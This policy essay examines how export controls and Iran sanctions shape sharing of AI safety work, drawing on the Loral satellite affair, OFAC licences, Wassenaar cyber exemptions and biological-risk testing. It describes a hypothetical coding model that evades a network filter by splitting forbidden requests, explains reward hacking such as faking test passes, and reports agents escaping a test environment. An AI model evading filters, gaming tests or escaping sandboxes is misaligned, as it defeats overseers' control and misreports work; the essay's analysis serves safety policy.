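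The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without prosecuting either company. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million civil settlement without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend the other $6 million on compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, faced 123 alleged violations and settled for $32 million in March 2003. They acknowledged that helping a launch company could aid missile development.

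Lockheed Martin had already settled for $13 million in 2000 over its assessment of a Chinese motor that moves satellites into their final orbit. The Pentagon had blacked out all but five of the report's fifty pages, and the State Department charged that even this version gave China technical help. (Lockheed had also sent uncensored copies to a partly Chinese-owned customer in Hong Kong, according to the charges.)

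Congress responded in 1998 with a law that returned commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), starting in March 1999. The Clinton administration had moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules for dual-use goods in 1996.

The law was a poorly aimed response. Congress passed it before the Cox committee had finished its report, and the State Department had licensed the satellites in two of the three crashes. Stricter rules for satellites would not have stopped Loral's fax, which broke an existing rule that advice about rockets needed the State Department's permission.

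The new rules soon caused problems. By the end of 1999, according to Johnston and colleagues, the State Department could not process licences predictably and some foreign customers no longer wanted American satellites. The rules restricted allies as much as other countries. Universities that built research satellites had to register as munitions contractors and get a security plan approved before they could hold even preliminary scientific discussions. The Los Angeles Times' *The China Spy Scandal That Never Was* quoted the Stanford group as calling the change "probably the most damaging consequence" of the affair for American leadership in space.

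American manufacturers lost market share over the following decade, while European ones advertised satellites without controlled American parts. The rules were probably one reason for the loss, but the telecoms crash also cut demand for satellites. Separate sanctions over missile proliferation also blocked American satellite exports to China from September 2001.

A law signed in January 2013 allowed the president to undo much of the change, and in 2014, after fifteen years, most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules. The law kept a ban, which the president can waive, on sending satellites to China or launching them there. But the State Department still controlled help with analyzing foreign launch failures under the munitions rules, whoever had built the satellite.

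### A model that got past its filter

These cases suggest a test for AI, which is whether advice on why a system failed also helps the recipient make it work better. For a rocket it nearly always does, since a rocket that fails less often is a better rocket. But even the 1996 review included some advice with little military value. The reviewers were very concerned about safety around the launch site, and moving villagers further from the pad would not improve a missile.

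Suppose a Chinese company is testing a coding model behind a filter that should keep it off the internet. The model gets through, and the company asks an American developer to study the logs. The developer finds that the filter checked each network request separately, while the model had split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. It advises the company to check requests together. This advice closes the gap without making the model more capable, so it is fairly safe to share. But it also explains how to get past similar filters, so the American developer should check its own before sending it.

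The engineers then ask why the model produced such requests, and find that its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. A better reward might stop the behaviour, but like many training methods, it might also make the model more useful in general, to an army as well as to the company. Advice on improving the reward is therefore much closer to the diagnosis of the guidance unit.

The company would also see the engineers replay the run from a saved point, change one condition at a time and reject explanations that fitted only part of the log. It could use the same approach on every later model. The interagency team worried most about this kind of transfer in 1998, but it is probably less serious for AI, because much of the method is public and Chinese companies already debug advanced models. It would be more serious if the Americans brought unpublished tools for tracing what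 happens inside a model.

The law is also looser for most AI work than it was for rockets. Under the munitions rules, an expert who shares only public information can still be providing a defence service, because choosing what to point out conveys expertise. The Cox committee gave the example of an encyclopedia article. Anyone may give one to a foreigner, but an experienced engineer who hands it over during a technical discussion may need a licence. The EAR have no such general rule, though their limits on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence would still apply.

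One sensible arrangement would be to disclose the fault in the filter and decide separately about the training advice and the tools. The developer would have to agree on this with its government before anything went wrong. Loral's reviewers had promised their findings by 10 May because the company had to decide whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket. The manager who briefed them said there was no time to get a licence.

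Even a careful division could let information through. The same manager told the reviewers that they could ask questions without a licence, but when they asked why the reading from the follow-up frame had stayed flat, the question pointed the Chinese engineers towards the part that had failed. An American engineer who asks why the filter's log shows so many small requests in a row also gives away much of the diagnosis.

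## Safety exceptions in the sanctions on Iran

The manager who briefed Loral's rocket reviewers thought there was no time to get a licence. A government can reduce that problem by writing a safety exception into its rules before anyone needs it. American sanctions forbid almost all trade with Iran, including advice, but for years they contained one exception for the safety of passenger aircraft and another for communication tools, including software that protects users from malware and surveillance.

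The two exceptions rely on different kinds of permission. A specific licence is OFAC's written permission for one applicant to carry out particular transactions. A general licence is a published rule that lets anyone who meets its conditions carry out a type of transaction without applying. Using a general licence is faster, but the supplier must judge for itself whether it qualifies and is liable for penalties if it is wrong.

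### Aircraft parts, one application at a time

Under its *Aircraft safety* (2012), OFAC could grant specific licences, case by case, for goods, services and technology to ensure the safety of civil aviation and the safe operation of American-made passenger aircraft. Applicants had to link the proposed export to safety. According to Sanction Law's *Aircraft Safety in Iran*, some applicants misread the provision and cited only a need to export certain goods.

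OFAC's willingness to use this power depended on diplomacy. In January 2014, during an interim nuclear agreement, OFAC promised in its *Statement of Licensing Policy* (2014) to look favourably on safety requests. Of the airlines on the Treasury's blacklist, the policy covered only Iran Air, the national carrier. The full nuclear deal, concluded in July 2015, went well beyond safety. Once it took effect in January 2016, OFAC could license the sale of whole airliners for civil use. After the United States left the deal in 2018, it revoked the 2016 policy and kept the older, narrower one.

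OFAC doesn't publish its specific licences, so most of what is known about them comes from the companies that receive them. Boeing and General Electric said in 2014 that they had received licences. General Electric's allowed it to overhaul 18 engines it had sold to Iran in the 1970s. Boeing later reported $120,000 of revenue in one quarter from manuals, drawings and charts for Iran Air. Iran Air ordered about 200 aircraft after the nuclear deal took effect. It received three jets from Airbus, thirteen turboprops from the European manufacturer ATR and no aircraft from Boeing before Washington cancelled the licences.

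The licences got some parts and aircraft to Iran, but it is much harder to say whether they made flying there safer. In February 2018 an ATR aircraft of Iran's Aseman Airlines hit a mountain, killing all 66 people on board. The aircraft had stood idle for years for lack of parts before it returned to service, but Iranian investigators mainly blamed the crew. Accident counts also don't capture the service lost when an airline grounds aircraft it can't repair.

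The best argument against the exception is that parts that keep an airliner safe also keep it available for military use. In *Treasury Grounds Iranian Airlines with Sweeping Sanctions Action*, the U.S. Treasury accuses the Iranian government of using the country's airlines to move weapons and military personnel. The press release also reports that Mahan Air, a blacklisted airline, obtained at least three Boeing 777s in summer 2026 through the United Arab Emirates and Oman. Opponents of licensing can cite this as a reason not to trust Iranian buyers. Supporters can reply that the ban failed to keep the aircraft out, and that passengers on smuggled aircraft depend on proper maintenance as much as anyone.

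### The aircraft policy in late 2026

In August 2026, after a war with Iran and a failed attempt at a settlement, the Treasury began a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. On 8 September it sanctioned the 27 active Iranian airlines it had not already blacklisted. The same day, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended the aircraft-safety policy indefinitely.

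OFAC also suspended permissions that mattered to foreign airlines, including those for emergency repairs and for flying American-made aircraft into Iran. The suspension of flight permissions affects nearly every airline, because virtually all commercial aircraft contain at least 10 per cent American-controlled content (Epstein, Connor and colleagues, 2026, *OFAC Suspends General License J-1 and Grounds Iran's Aviation Sector*). Companies had 15 days to wind down the affected activities.

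OFAC said that it would still consider aviation safety requests case by case, which seems similar to the policy it had just suspended. Two days later, however, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) announced that the agency would refuse specific licences for Iran by default, except where the law requires them or in circumstances such as a risk to life, limb or environmental safety. A replacement for a cracked engine part could probably still qualify, but a routine update to a maintenance manual would be harder to justify, and the applicant no longer has an active rule to cite. The applicant's customer would also almost certainly be a sanctioned airline.

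### Communication tools under a standing licence

The communications exception began in 2010 as a general licence for certain services and software for personal communication over the internet. In 2013, General License D added paid versions and a list of approved items, according to OFAC's *Publication of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware Incident to Communications* (2024). A 2014 revision, D-1, added more. OFAC then left the licence unchanged for over eight years, as Gibson Dunn's *United States Expands Sanctions Authorization of Internet-Based Activities* (2022) notes, although the internet changed a great deal in that time.

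General License D-2 followed on 23 September 2022, during large protests in Iran. It covered social media, video calls, online learning platforms, automated translation and user authentication, along with cloud services that support them. It also dropped the requirement that communications be "personal", so companies no longer had to guess what Iranian customers were using a product for. In May 2024 OFAC moved D-2 into its permanent regulations, at section 560.540. OFAC (2024) said the aim was to help ordinary Iranians resist censorship and surveillance.

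Anyone in the United States, and any American abroad, may supply these services to people in Iran without applying for permission. OFAC specifies that the licence covers supporting software only in the less sensitive export classes, such as EAR99 and some mass-market encryption products. The list of approved items includes anti-virus programs, tools for avoiding surveillance, and laptops, though OFAC (2024) added a limit on the laptops' computing power.

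The exceptions mostly exclude blacklisted people and organisations. They also exclude the Iranian government, except for free services and software that are available to everyone. This can affect research, because a state university may count as part of the government.

OFAC did not suspend this licence in August or September 2026. The law firm Davis Polk, in *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026), expected further suspensions if the conflict continued, so a supplier can't assume that the licence will last. The regulation also allows case-by-case applications for projects that the standing licence doesn't cover. Baker McKenzie gives the example of Iranian developers who write and host anti-surveillance software. Since 10 September, these applications have probably faced the same presumption of refusal as other licence applications.

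Some useful tools did become available. Google released its Chrome browser in Iran in 2011 but blocked internet addresses linked to the government. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, restricted Iranian accounts in 2019 and restored full service in January 2021, after working with the Treasury for about two years to get a specific licence. Starlink's satellite internet also reached Iranian users after D-2, but the exception in American law couldn't make Iran's government accept the service, so people had to smuggle in the terminals.

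### Why companies refuse lawful business

Companies often avoid supplying Iran even when the law allows it. In 2018 the messaging company Slack, trying to comply with sanctions, closed the accounts of people outside Iran, some of whom had only visited the country. It later apologised. Closing too many accounts was safer for Slack than missing some that violated the sanctions.

Banks are a large part of the problem. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for certain sanctioned Iranians can lose its accounts in the United States. This is called a secondary sanction because it penalises foreigners for dealings that American law would not otherwise forbid. A bank earns only a small fee on a payment for a spare part, but may have to check the buyer, the part and the licence. Refusing all Iranian business is often cheaper, and when banks do that, even a supplier with a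 valid licence can't get paid.

Liability deters the suppliers themselves. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on a strict-liability basis, so a company may have to pay even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules. In August 2026 OFAC also exposed anyone working in Iran's "technology" sector to sanctions, but it didn't define the sector (International Trade Insights, 2026). An Iranian AI laboratory that is a permitted customer could be blacklisted a week later. People who report violations can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026).

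Damage to reputation is harder to measure, but Boeing's experience suggests that it matters. Members of Congress publicly attacked the company for its sale to Iran Air, even though government policy at the time allowed it.

Companies may make little use of a permission they don't trust to last, as two temporary oil licences showed in 2026. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Authorizes Sale Of Iranian Oil For 60 Days* (2026) reports that many American institutions avoided the one issued in March. A broader one followed on 22 June. A week later, National Law Review's *OFAC’s General License X and the Easing of Iran Energy Sanctions* (2026) warned companies about European and British sanctions, restrictive clauses in their contracts with banks, and the chance that Washington would end the licence early. OFAC revoked it on 7 July, more than six weeks before it was due to expire. A safety software company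 would have to consider the same risks, even though its business is very different from oil.

An AI developer with a similar exception might avoid the bank problem by giving its tool away. It would then have no revenue to offset the lawyers' fees, the risk of a penalty and the bad publicity, so it might be even more inclined to do nothing. A specific licence gives more certainty about a named customer, which is presumably why GitHub pursued one. But after a two-year wait, both the tool and the model it was meant to protect would probably be obsolete.

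Governments could ease fears about lawful supply by naming approved products, giving banks written assurances and promising notice before they withdraw a permission. Notice is especially important for hosted tools because they stop working when the developer cuts off access, whereas an airline can keep using a part it has already fitted after the licence ends. An Iranian user that removed its own filter while relying on a hosted one could end up worse protected than before the exception.

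### AI safety tools under the existing exceptions

OFAC wrote neither exception with AI safety in mind, so the following is a reading of the rules rather than anything OFAC has confirmed.

| What someone wants to provide | Likely position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A published paper on filters | Exempt as informational material |
| Malware or phishing detection in a messaging service | Allowed under the communications licence, unless the user is barred |
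| A hosted filter for an Iranian laboratory's own model | Probably outside the communications licence, unless the model is part of a covered service |
| Private tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Needs a specific licence, which OFAC would presumably refuse |
| Advice on incident reporting or on when to release a model | A service, with no obvious exception |
| A workshop with Iranian researchers in another country | Services for it were allowed under a general licence until OFAC suspended it in August |
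| A safety check of AI software on an American-made airliner | Needs a specific licence and probably a clear risk to life |

An American may sell anti-virus software to Iran but may not advise an Iranian laboratory on reporting accidents, even though RAND considers management practices the safest subject for exchanges with China. On 10 September 2026 OFAC announced that one person would pay $1,427,230 for providing management consulting and advice to a leading Iranian software company. That person had also received Iranian dividends and bought property in Iran, so the case is a poor guide to how OFAC would treat unpaid safety advice, but it is still likely to scare people away from giving it.

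General chatbots are a difficult case. Automated translation is a permitted service, and chatbots do it well, but they also write code and answer questions about chemistry. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left Iran off their lists of supported countries, so they do not have to decide how much of what a chatbot does counts as communication.

The exception for risks to life could help in an emergency. If an American developer discovered that its model was recommending fatal drug doses in an Iranian hospital, it would have a strong case for a licence to help fix the fault. A developer that wanted to test an Iranian model for a small risk of catastrophe years from now would have a much weaker case, even if the expected number of deaths were higher, because it couldn't show that anyone was in immediate danger.

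## Licence exemptions for vulnerability reports and biological-risk tests

Defenders in some fields need to know how attacks work. A software company can't repair a flaw until someone explains how an intruder would use it, and a biologist can't tell whether an AI model would help to make a weapon without reading its answers about pathogens. Export controls on spyware and biological weapons therefore restricted some of the people who defend against them. In 2017, governments agreed to exempt reports of software flaws. As of December 2025, American lawyers were still asking for an exemption for biological tests of AI models.

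### A spyware rule that caught security researchers

The Arab uprisings of 2011 drew attention to Western companies whose software helped repressive governments spy on dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Britain and France then persuaded the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add controls on products and technology related to "intrusion software" to their common lists in 2013. Intrusion software hides from monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. The controls cover the technology for developing this software and the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, such as the toolkits that spyware companies sell to police forces, but not the software itself.

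The definition of intrusion software depends on what a program does, and a defender's program often does the same thing as a spy's. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its maker never intended. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, argued that even a typical demonstration on Windows, which only opens the calculator, would count as intrusion software.

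The first American attempt to apply the decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), made matters worse. It proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would by default refuse licences for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The controls also covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities. EFF (2015), an American digital-rights group, complained that Wassenaar did not require all this and that Britain's version did not restrict vulnerability reporting.

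Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because the draft rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and some conversations. Bratus had many foreign graduate students, and explaining an unpublished flaw to one of them on campus could be a deemed export. He couldn't always avoid this by publishing the flaw, because manufacturers often let researchers examine their devices only under a confidentiality agreement. The draft rule could also have restricted purely defensive tools, such as an exploit Cisco had released against a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files.

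BIS said that information about a flaw, including its causes, would stay free of control. Google replied that such information could sometimes be controlled. Bratus explained that controlled and uncontrolled information were hard to separate because a detailed account of what causes an unknown flaw gives the reader most of what they need to exploit it. Software companies also prioritize flaws that someone can reliably exploit, so they might ignore a report that left out the controlled part.

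These critics would have had to apply for the licences themselves, and nobody could check Google's estimate because the draft never took effect. But their technical argument was sound, and BIS came to accept much of it. After receiving almost 300 comments, BIS dropped the draft, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar to seek narrower wording. They failed in December 2016 but succeeded a year later.

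Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the talks as a technical expert, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that licensing under the old wording could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. She names no response that the controls did delay, although she says every member except the United States had already adopted them.

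### What the 2017 exemptions allow

The members replaced "operate or communicate with" intrusion software with the narrower "command and control", which better describes a spyware toolkit. They also exempted basic software updates authorised by the system's owner. Most importantly, they removed "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) brought these changes into American law. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, so that it can be resolved. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a cyber incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both the recipient and the purpose must qualify. The bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) list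 possible recipients, including system administrators, software developers, emergency response teams and organisers of "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for finding flaws.

The definition includes joint analysis, so a researcher can explain how an attack works as well as hand over a sample. This addresses much of Bratus's complaint, but the definition does not cover two researchers in different countries who compare unpublished attack methods with no particular flaw to fix. Some commenters asked BIS to add such exchanges, but it refused in its final rule of May 2022, available on govinfo. It argued that much of what worried them, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming products with flaws, had never needed a licence.

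Wassenaar members change the control lists by consensus, so Russia, a member, had to accept the exemption. China is not a member and had no part in writing the exemption, but Chinese companies can still receive reports under it.

### Who can receive security tools from the United States

The exemption for technology does not cover the tools themselves, such as software that controls many exploits at once so that a company can test its own defences. For these tools, BIS created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Like an OFAC general licence, a licence exception lets anyone who meets its conditions proceed without applying for a licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* explains.

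The conditions, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* with text to 6 August 2026, depend mainly on the recipient:

| Recipient | Can an exporter use the exception? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No |
| A Chinese government body | No, even to help it fix a flaw |
| A private company in China | Only to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident |
| A bank, insurer, hospital or American subsidiary in China | Yes, for tools related to intrusion software |
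| A Chinese citizen in the United States | Yes, unless the person is acting for the Chinese government |
| A company or government in most allied countries | Yes |

Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will break into systems without the owner's permission. The Entity List, the limits on helping military intelligence and the stricter rules for Russia still apply.

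The ban on government users also covers states that BIS lists only for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile concerns, although private companies in those states can receive the tools. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan are partly exempt. Their national response teams can receive tools to deal with incidents, and their police and courts can receive digital traces of an attack on a bank or hospital.

"Government" here includes state research institutes and anyone acting for a government, as well as utilities, airports and railways in which the state holds at least 25 per cent of the votes or appoints most of the board. Banks, insurers and hospitals don't count. On a plain reading, an American could therefore send a testing tool to a state-owned bank in Beijing without a licence but not to a state-owned power company, even though an attack on the power company might hurt more people.

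The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the exemption for technology applies to every type of recipient. An American could therefore explain a flaw to China's national response team to get it fixed, but would need a licence to send the team the testing tool. The FAQs are less clear, because one answer states that exports to governments such as China's need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. A cautious exporter would probably ask BIS first. An American who wanted to explain a flaw to an Iranian agency would also have to deal with the Office of Foreign Assets Control.

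Suppose an American AI developer finds that a private Chinese laboratory's server software lets strangers read users' conversations. The developer can explain the flaw to the laboratory and send an exploit that proves it, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not put exploits themselves on its control list. It can also send a controlled tool if the laboratory needs one for the repair. If the developer runs a training day for the laboratory's security staff and a few Chinese officials join, it needs a licence before it releases any controlled tools at the event. BIS gives almost the same case in its FAQs.

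The developer could also test the laboratory's defences from an American server without handing over the tool. Neither the FAQs nor BIS's earlier opinions on hosted software treat this as an export.

BIS expected the new rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year across the whole industry, at a paperwork cost of $2,520. Google had feared that it alone would have to file thousands under the 2015 draft. The gap suggests that the exemptions gave researchers much of what they wanted, but BIS based its figure on export shipments and general trade data, which are a poor guide to how often engineers discuss flaws by email. One commenter called the cost estimate far too low but did not offer another.

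One company objected that it would have to check whether researchers had government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because without it a listed government could obtain the tools through a private individual.

### Biological tests before a model's release

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes testers asking a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, or to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Testers also try to persuade the model to bypass its safeguards. These tests produce prompts, answers and reports, some of which may contain legally controlled information.

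Suppose a developer in San Francisco asks a foreign biologist on its staff to judge whether a model's instructions for making ricin, a poison, would work. The EAR control unpublished technology for producing ricin and certain pathogens, such as Nipah virus and the 1918 influenza strain. The model's instructions may count as such technology because, as Just Security explains, the definition depends on the content, not on who or what produced it. If they do, showing them to the biologist is a deemed export, even in the same office.

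The exclusion for published information often doesn't cover biological-risk tests. Developers keep test results confidential, and a model trained only on public papers can combine their contents into instructions that none of the papers contains.

Whether a biologist needs a licence depends heavily on nationality. For some biological technology, the EAR require no licence for the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls against chemical and biological weapons and includes most Western allies. A British expert could probably read the ricin instructions without a licence, but a Chinese expert without permanent residency might need one. Another exception covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence, which might help a government testing institute.

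The munitions rules that Loral broke are stricter. They cover biological agents that someone has designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude these agents. If the model starts to explain how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the developer needs the State Department's permission before showing the answer to the British expert. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that many of the best specialists come from Canada, Britain and the EU. The munitions rules are probably the larger obstacle for those specialists.

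Permission from either agency can take a month or more, but developers try to finish these tests within weeks. One round of testing may need several permissions, for different experts and from both agencies. A developer might postpone the release while competitors go ahead, use only American testers and lose expertise, test less, or test without permission and risk prosecution.

Both agencies can grant permission for several years of repeated exchanges with named people, so a developer that plans ahead may have to wait for approval only once for each regular partner. Such permission is less useful when an unexpected result requires a new specialist, or when the model produces a kind of information that the permission doesn't cover.

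Even a team made up only of Americans faces some legal uncertainty, because Americans may not knowingly provide services that help to develop biological weapons. Getting a model to describe such a weapon in a safety test is very different from building one, and Bloomfield and colleagues think the law should treat it differently. But they want BIS to confirm that it does, since a researcher who guesses wrong could go to prison.

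It is unclear how much export controls have hindered testing. OpenAI complained to the White House on 27 October 2025 that they were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The complaint is evidence of a real inconvenience, but OpenAI benefits from lighter regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name any test that a developer dropped or weakened because of the rules.

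The first proposed remedy is guidance from BIS and the State Department. They would explain which permissions suit these tests, commit to answering requests by a fixed deadline, and confirm that genuine safety testing does not count as helping a weapons programme. The second is a narrow exception in each set of rules for approved organisations that test models or improve their safeguards. The exceptions might limit foreign participation to people from low-risk countries and require organisations to screen staff and keep records for government audits.

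There is also a case for keeping some legal pressure on developers. If a released model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export, so it has a reason to test the model carefully before release. Exempting everything a model produces would remove that incentive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want to exempt only the tests and the work on safeguards.

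### Why the biological exemption is harder to write

The company that wrote a program can usually fix its flaws, so a rule can name that company as a permitted recipient and repair as the permitted purpose. In a biological test, the AI developer can fix the model, but it already has the model's answers and needs to send them to outside experts who can judge how dangerous they are. A copy of the cyber exemption would protect reports to the developer but do little to protect disclosures to those experts.

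Fixing the problem also removes more of the danger for software flaws than for biological risks. A report on a software flaw becomes mostly harmless once users have installed the patch. If a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, the developer can block that answer in future, but anyone who has already read the instructions can still use them. Giving the wrong people access to biological-risk tests could therefore do damage for much longer than giving them a vulnerability report.

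A report on a software flaw covers one product, while biological tests cover every stage of making a weapon. Testers can't fully predict what they will have to discuss, and a single answer could move the conversation from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's stricter ones. The developer could reduce the problem by having foreign experts write the questions and Americans read the most sensitive answers. This would work for a quiz with clear answers, but less well when only the foreign expert can tell whether a protocol would succeed.

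Some biological work resembles software repair. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Switzerland showed that AI could help people get past this screening, and then helped to patch it. The screening companies are as easy to identify as software makers, so an exemption could reasonably start with reports to them.

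### Attack knowledge inside a defensive exemption

An exemption for defence also lets through some knowledge that helps attackers. A good report on a software flaw is useful to an attacker until users install the patch, and a recipient in a rival state may pass it on. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. An American who privately reports a flaw to a Chinese company may therefore also be informing the Chinese government, perhaps before anyone has fixed it.

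The exemption's limits reduce this risk but don't remove it. An American can't use the exemption to train a foreign organisation for offensive operations, even if the lessons use the same material as a defensive course. The EAR's ban on knowingly exporting items for weapons programmes also applies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces that ban back more than thirty years. All these limits depend heavily on what the exporter knows, so a recipient who lies convincingly can get past them.

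BIS also had to close a gap in its own exceptions. Adding encryption to a hacking tool could move it into a different category, where a separate exception didn't ban use for break-ins. The rule published on govinfo in May 2022 extended the ban to that exception.

The exemption still does more good than harm for most software flaws. Withholding a report leaves every user of the program exposed, often including Americans, and an attacker may find the flaw without the report. The argument is weaker when only a rival's army uses the software, or when an AI model finds flaws faster than companies can repair them.

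A good purpose is not enough to justify exempting biological information, because even a test run in good faith can produce instructions that remain dangerous afterwards. Screening the testers and auditing their records, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, makes more sense here than a general exemption for anyone trying to prevent harm. However, this would mainly help allies, because admission would be limited to low-risk countries. A Chinese developer that wanted American biologists to share their private tests would probably still need an individual licence, even if a dangerous answer from its model could threaten people everywhere.

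## AI safety methods that also make models more capable

Unlike nuclear weapon locks, many AI safety methods also make the recipient's system more useful, which makes them risky to share. The risk in sharing vulnerability reports and biological tests comes instead from the dangerous knowledge they contain.

Safety methods vary a lot in how much they also add to a model's capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues tried to rate this for whole areas of research in their 2025 paper, but they left out some of the methods that probably add the most to capabilities.

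### Four risks and four areas of research

The 22 researchers work mostly at universities and policy institutes in Europe and North America, and none lists a Chinese institution. They chose four areas in which countries already cooperate or prominent people have called for it, and asked how far cooperation in each would:

1. advance AI capabilities worldwide, including dangerous ones;
2. improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own;
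3. expose sensitive information about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure;
4. give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A rival can catch up without any advance in the world's best models. For example, if an American team teaches a Chinese team a technique that American companies already use, the American lead shrinks.

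| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

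Protocols include company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for guarding model weights. They do best because they mostly consist of knowledge that everyone involved already has. States and companies sometimes manipulate international standards for their own benefit. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese actors and telecoms standards, but consider such abuse the exception.

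The two sides can agree before verification which facts to check, such as how much computing power one of them used to train a model, so the check need not reveal anything new about the model. But an inspector who visits a data centre may also see its security systems, and a rival that helps build the checking tool could hide a flaw in it and use it to cheat.

Evaluations are rated riskier because testing whether a model could help with a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowledge that governments guard. Joint testing may also give a rival access to the model. Infrastructure, meaning shared software and computers for safety research, has the highest risk ratings because people can use it for almost anything. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train a harmful model. The researchers think partners would have a fair chance of noticing such misuse, and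 that one more software package would add little to the many that already exist.

These ratings are judgements supported by reasoning and earlier literature, not measurements, and the researchers did not estimate the benefits of cooperation. No rating is higher than moderate, but each one covers very different kinds of work. For example, a public test for biased answers and a secret test for pathogen design both count as evaluations. The table also has no ratings for training methods or interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, although the researchers mention training on human feedback as a safety technique that improves performance. So the table doesn't show that technical safety cooperation in general is only moderately risky.

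### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. According to RAND, developers can also use the ratings to instil any values, including Communist Party ideology.

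Chinese developers already use RLHF, so explaining the basic method to them would teach them little. It is harder to decide whether to share newer fixes, especially those for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might make a program pass its tests without making it work.

Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary reason its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Americans have good reason to want Chinese agents not to do the same. But fixing reward hacking would also produce coding agents that complete tasks instead of faking completion, which is what customers pay for. The safety gain and the product improvement would be nearly the same, so it is hard to see how a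 developer could share one without the other.

Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons to look for a fix for reward hacking. Colville quotes a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls the problem an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. An October briefing in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's countermeasures, among other subjects. An American developer that kept its own fix secret might therefore delay Chinese progress less than it expected.

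### Evaluations as training targets

A developer can use a test to train its model by running the model on the tasks many times, grading the attempts with a program, adjusting the model to make the successful ones more likely, and repeating. This works best when there are many tasks and a computer can grade them. A set of several hundred hacking exercises, each with a machine to break into and an automatic check for success, would be very useful for this. A short quiz about computer security would mostly teach the model the answers to that quiz.

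A model learns little from exercises it always fails, so a difficult test becomes more useful for training as models improve. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years' experience. Expert exercises that were nearly useless for training in 2023 may now be of some use.

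Testers also need elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance. Without them, a test may miss a dangerous ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Testers found the instruction valuable, and developers then built it into products. Sharing an elicitation technique could give away more capability than sharing the test questions, since the technique may improve the model at many tasks besides those in the test.

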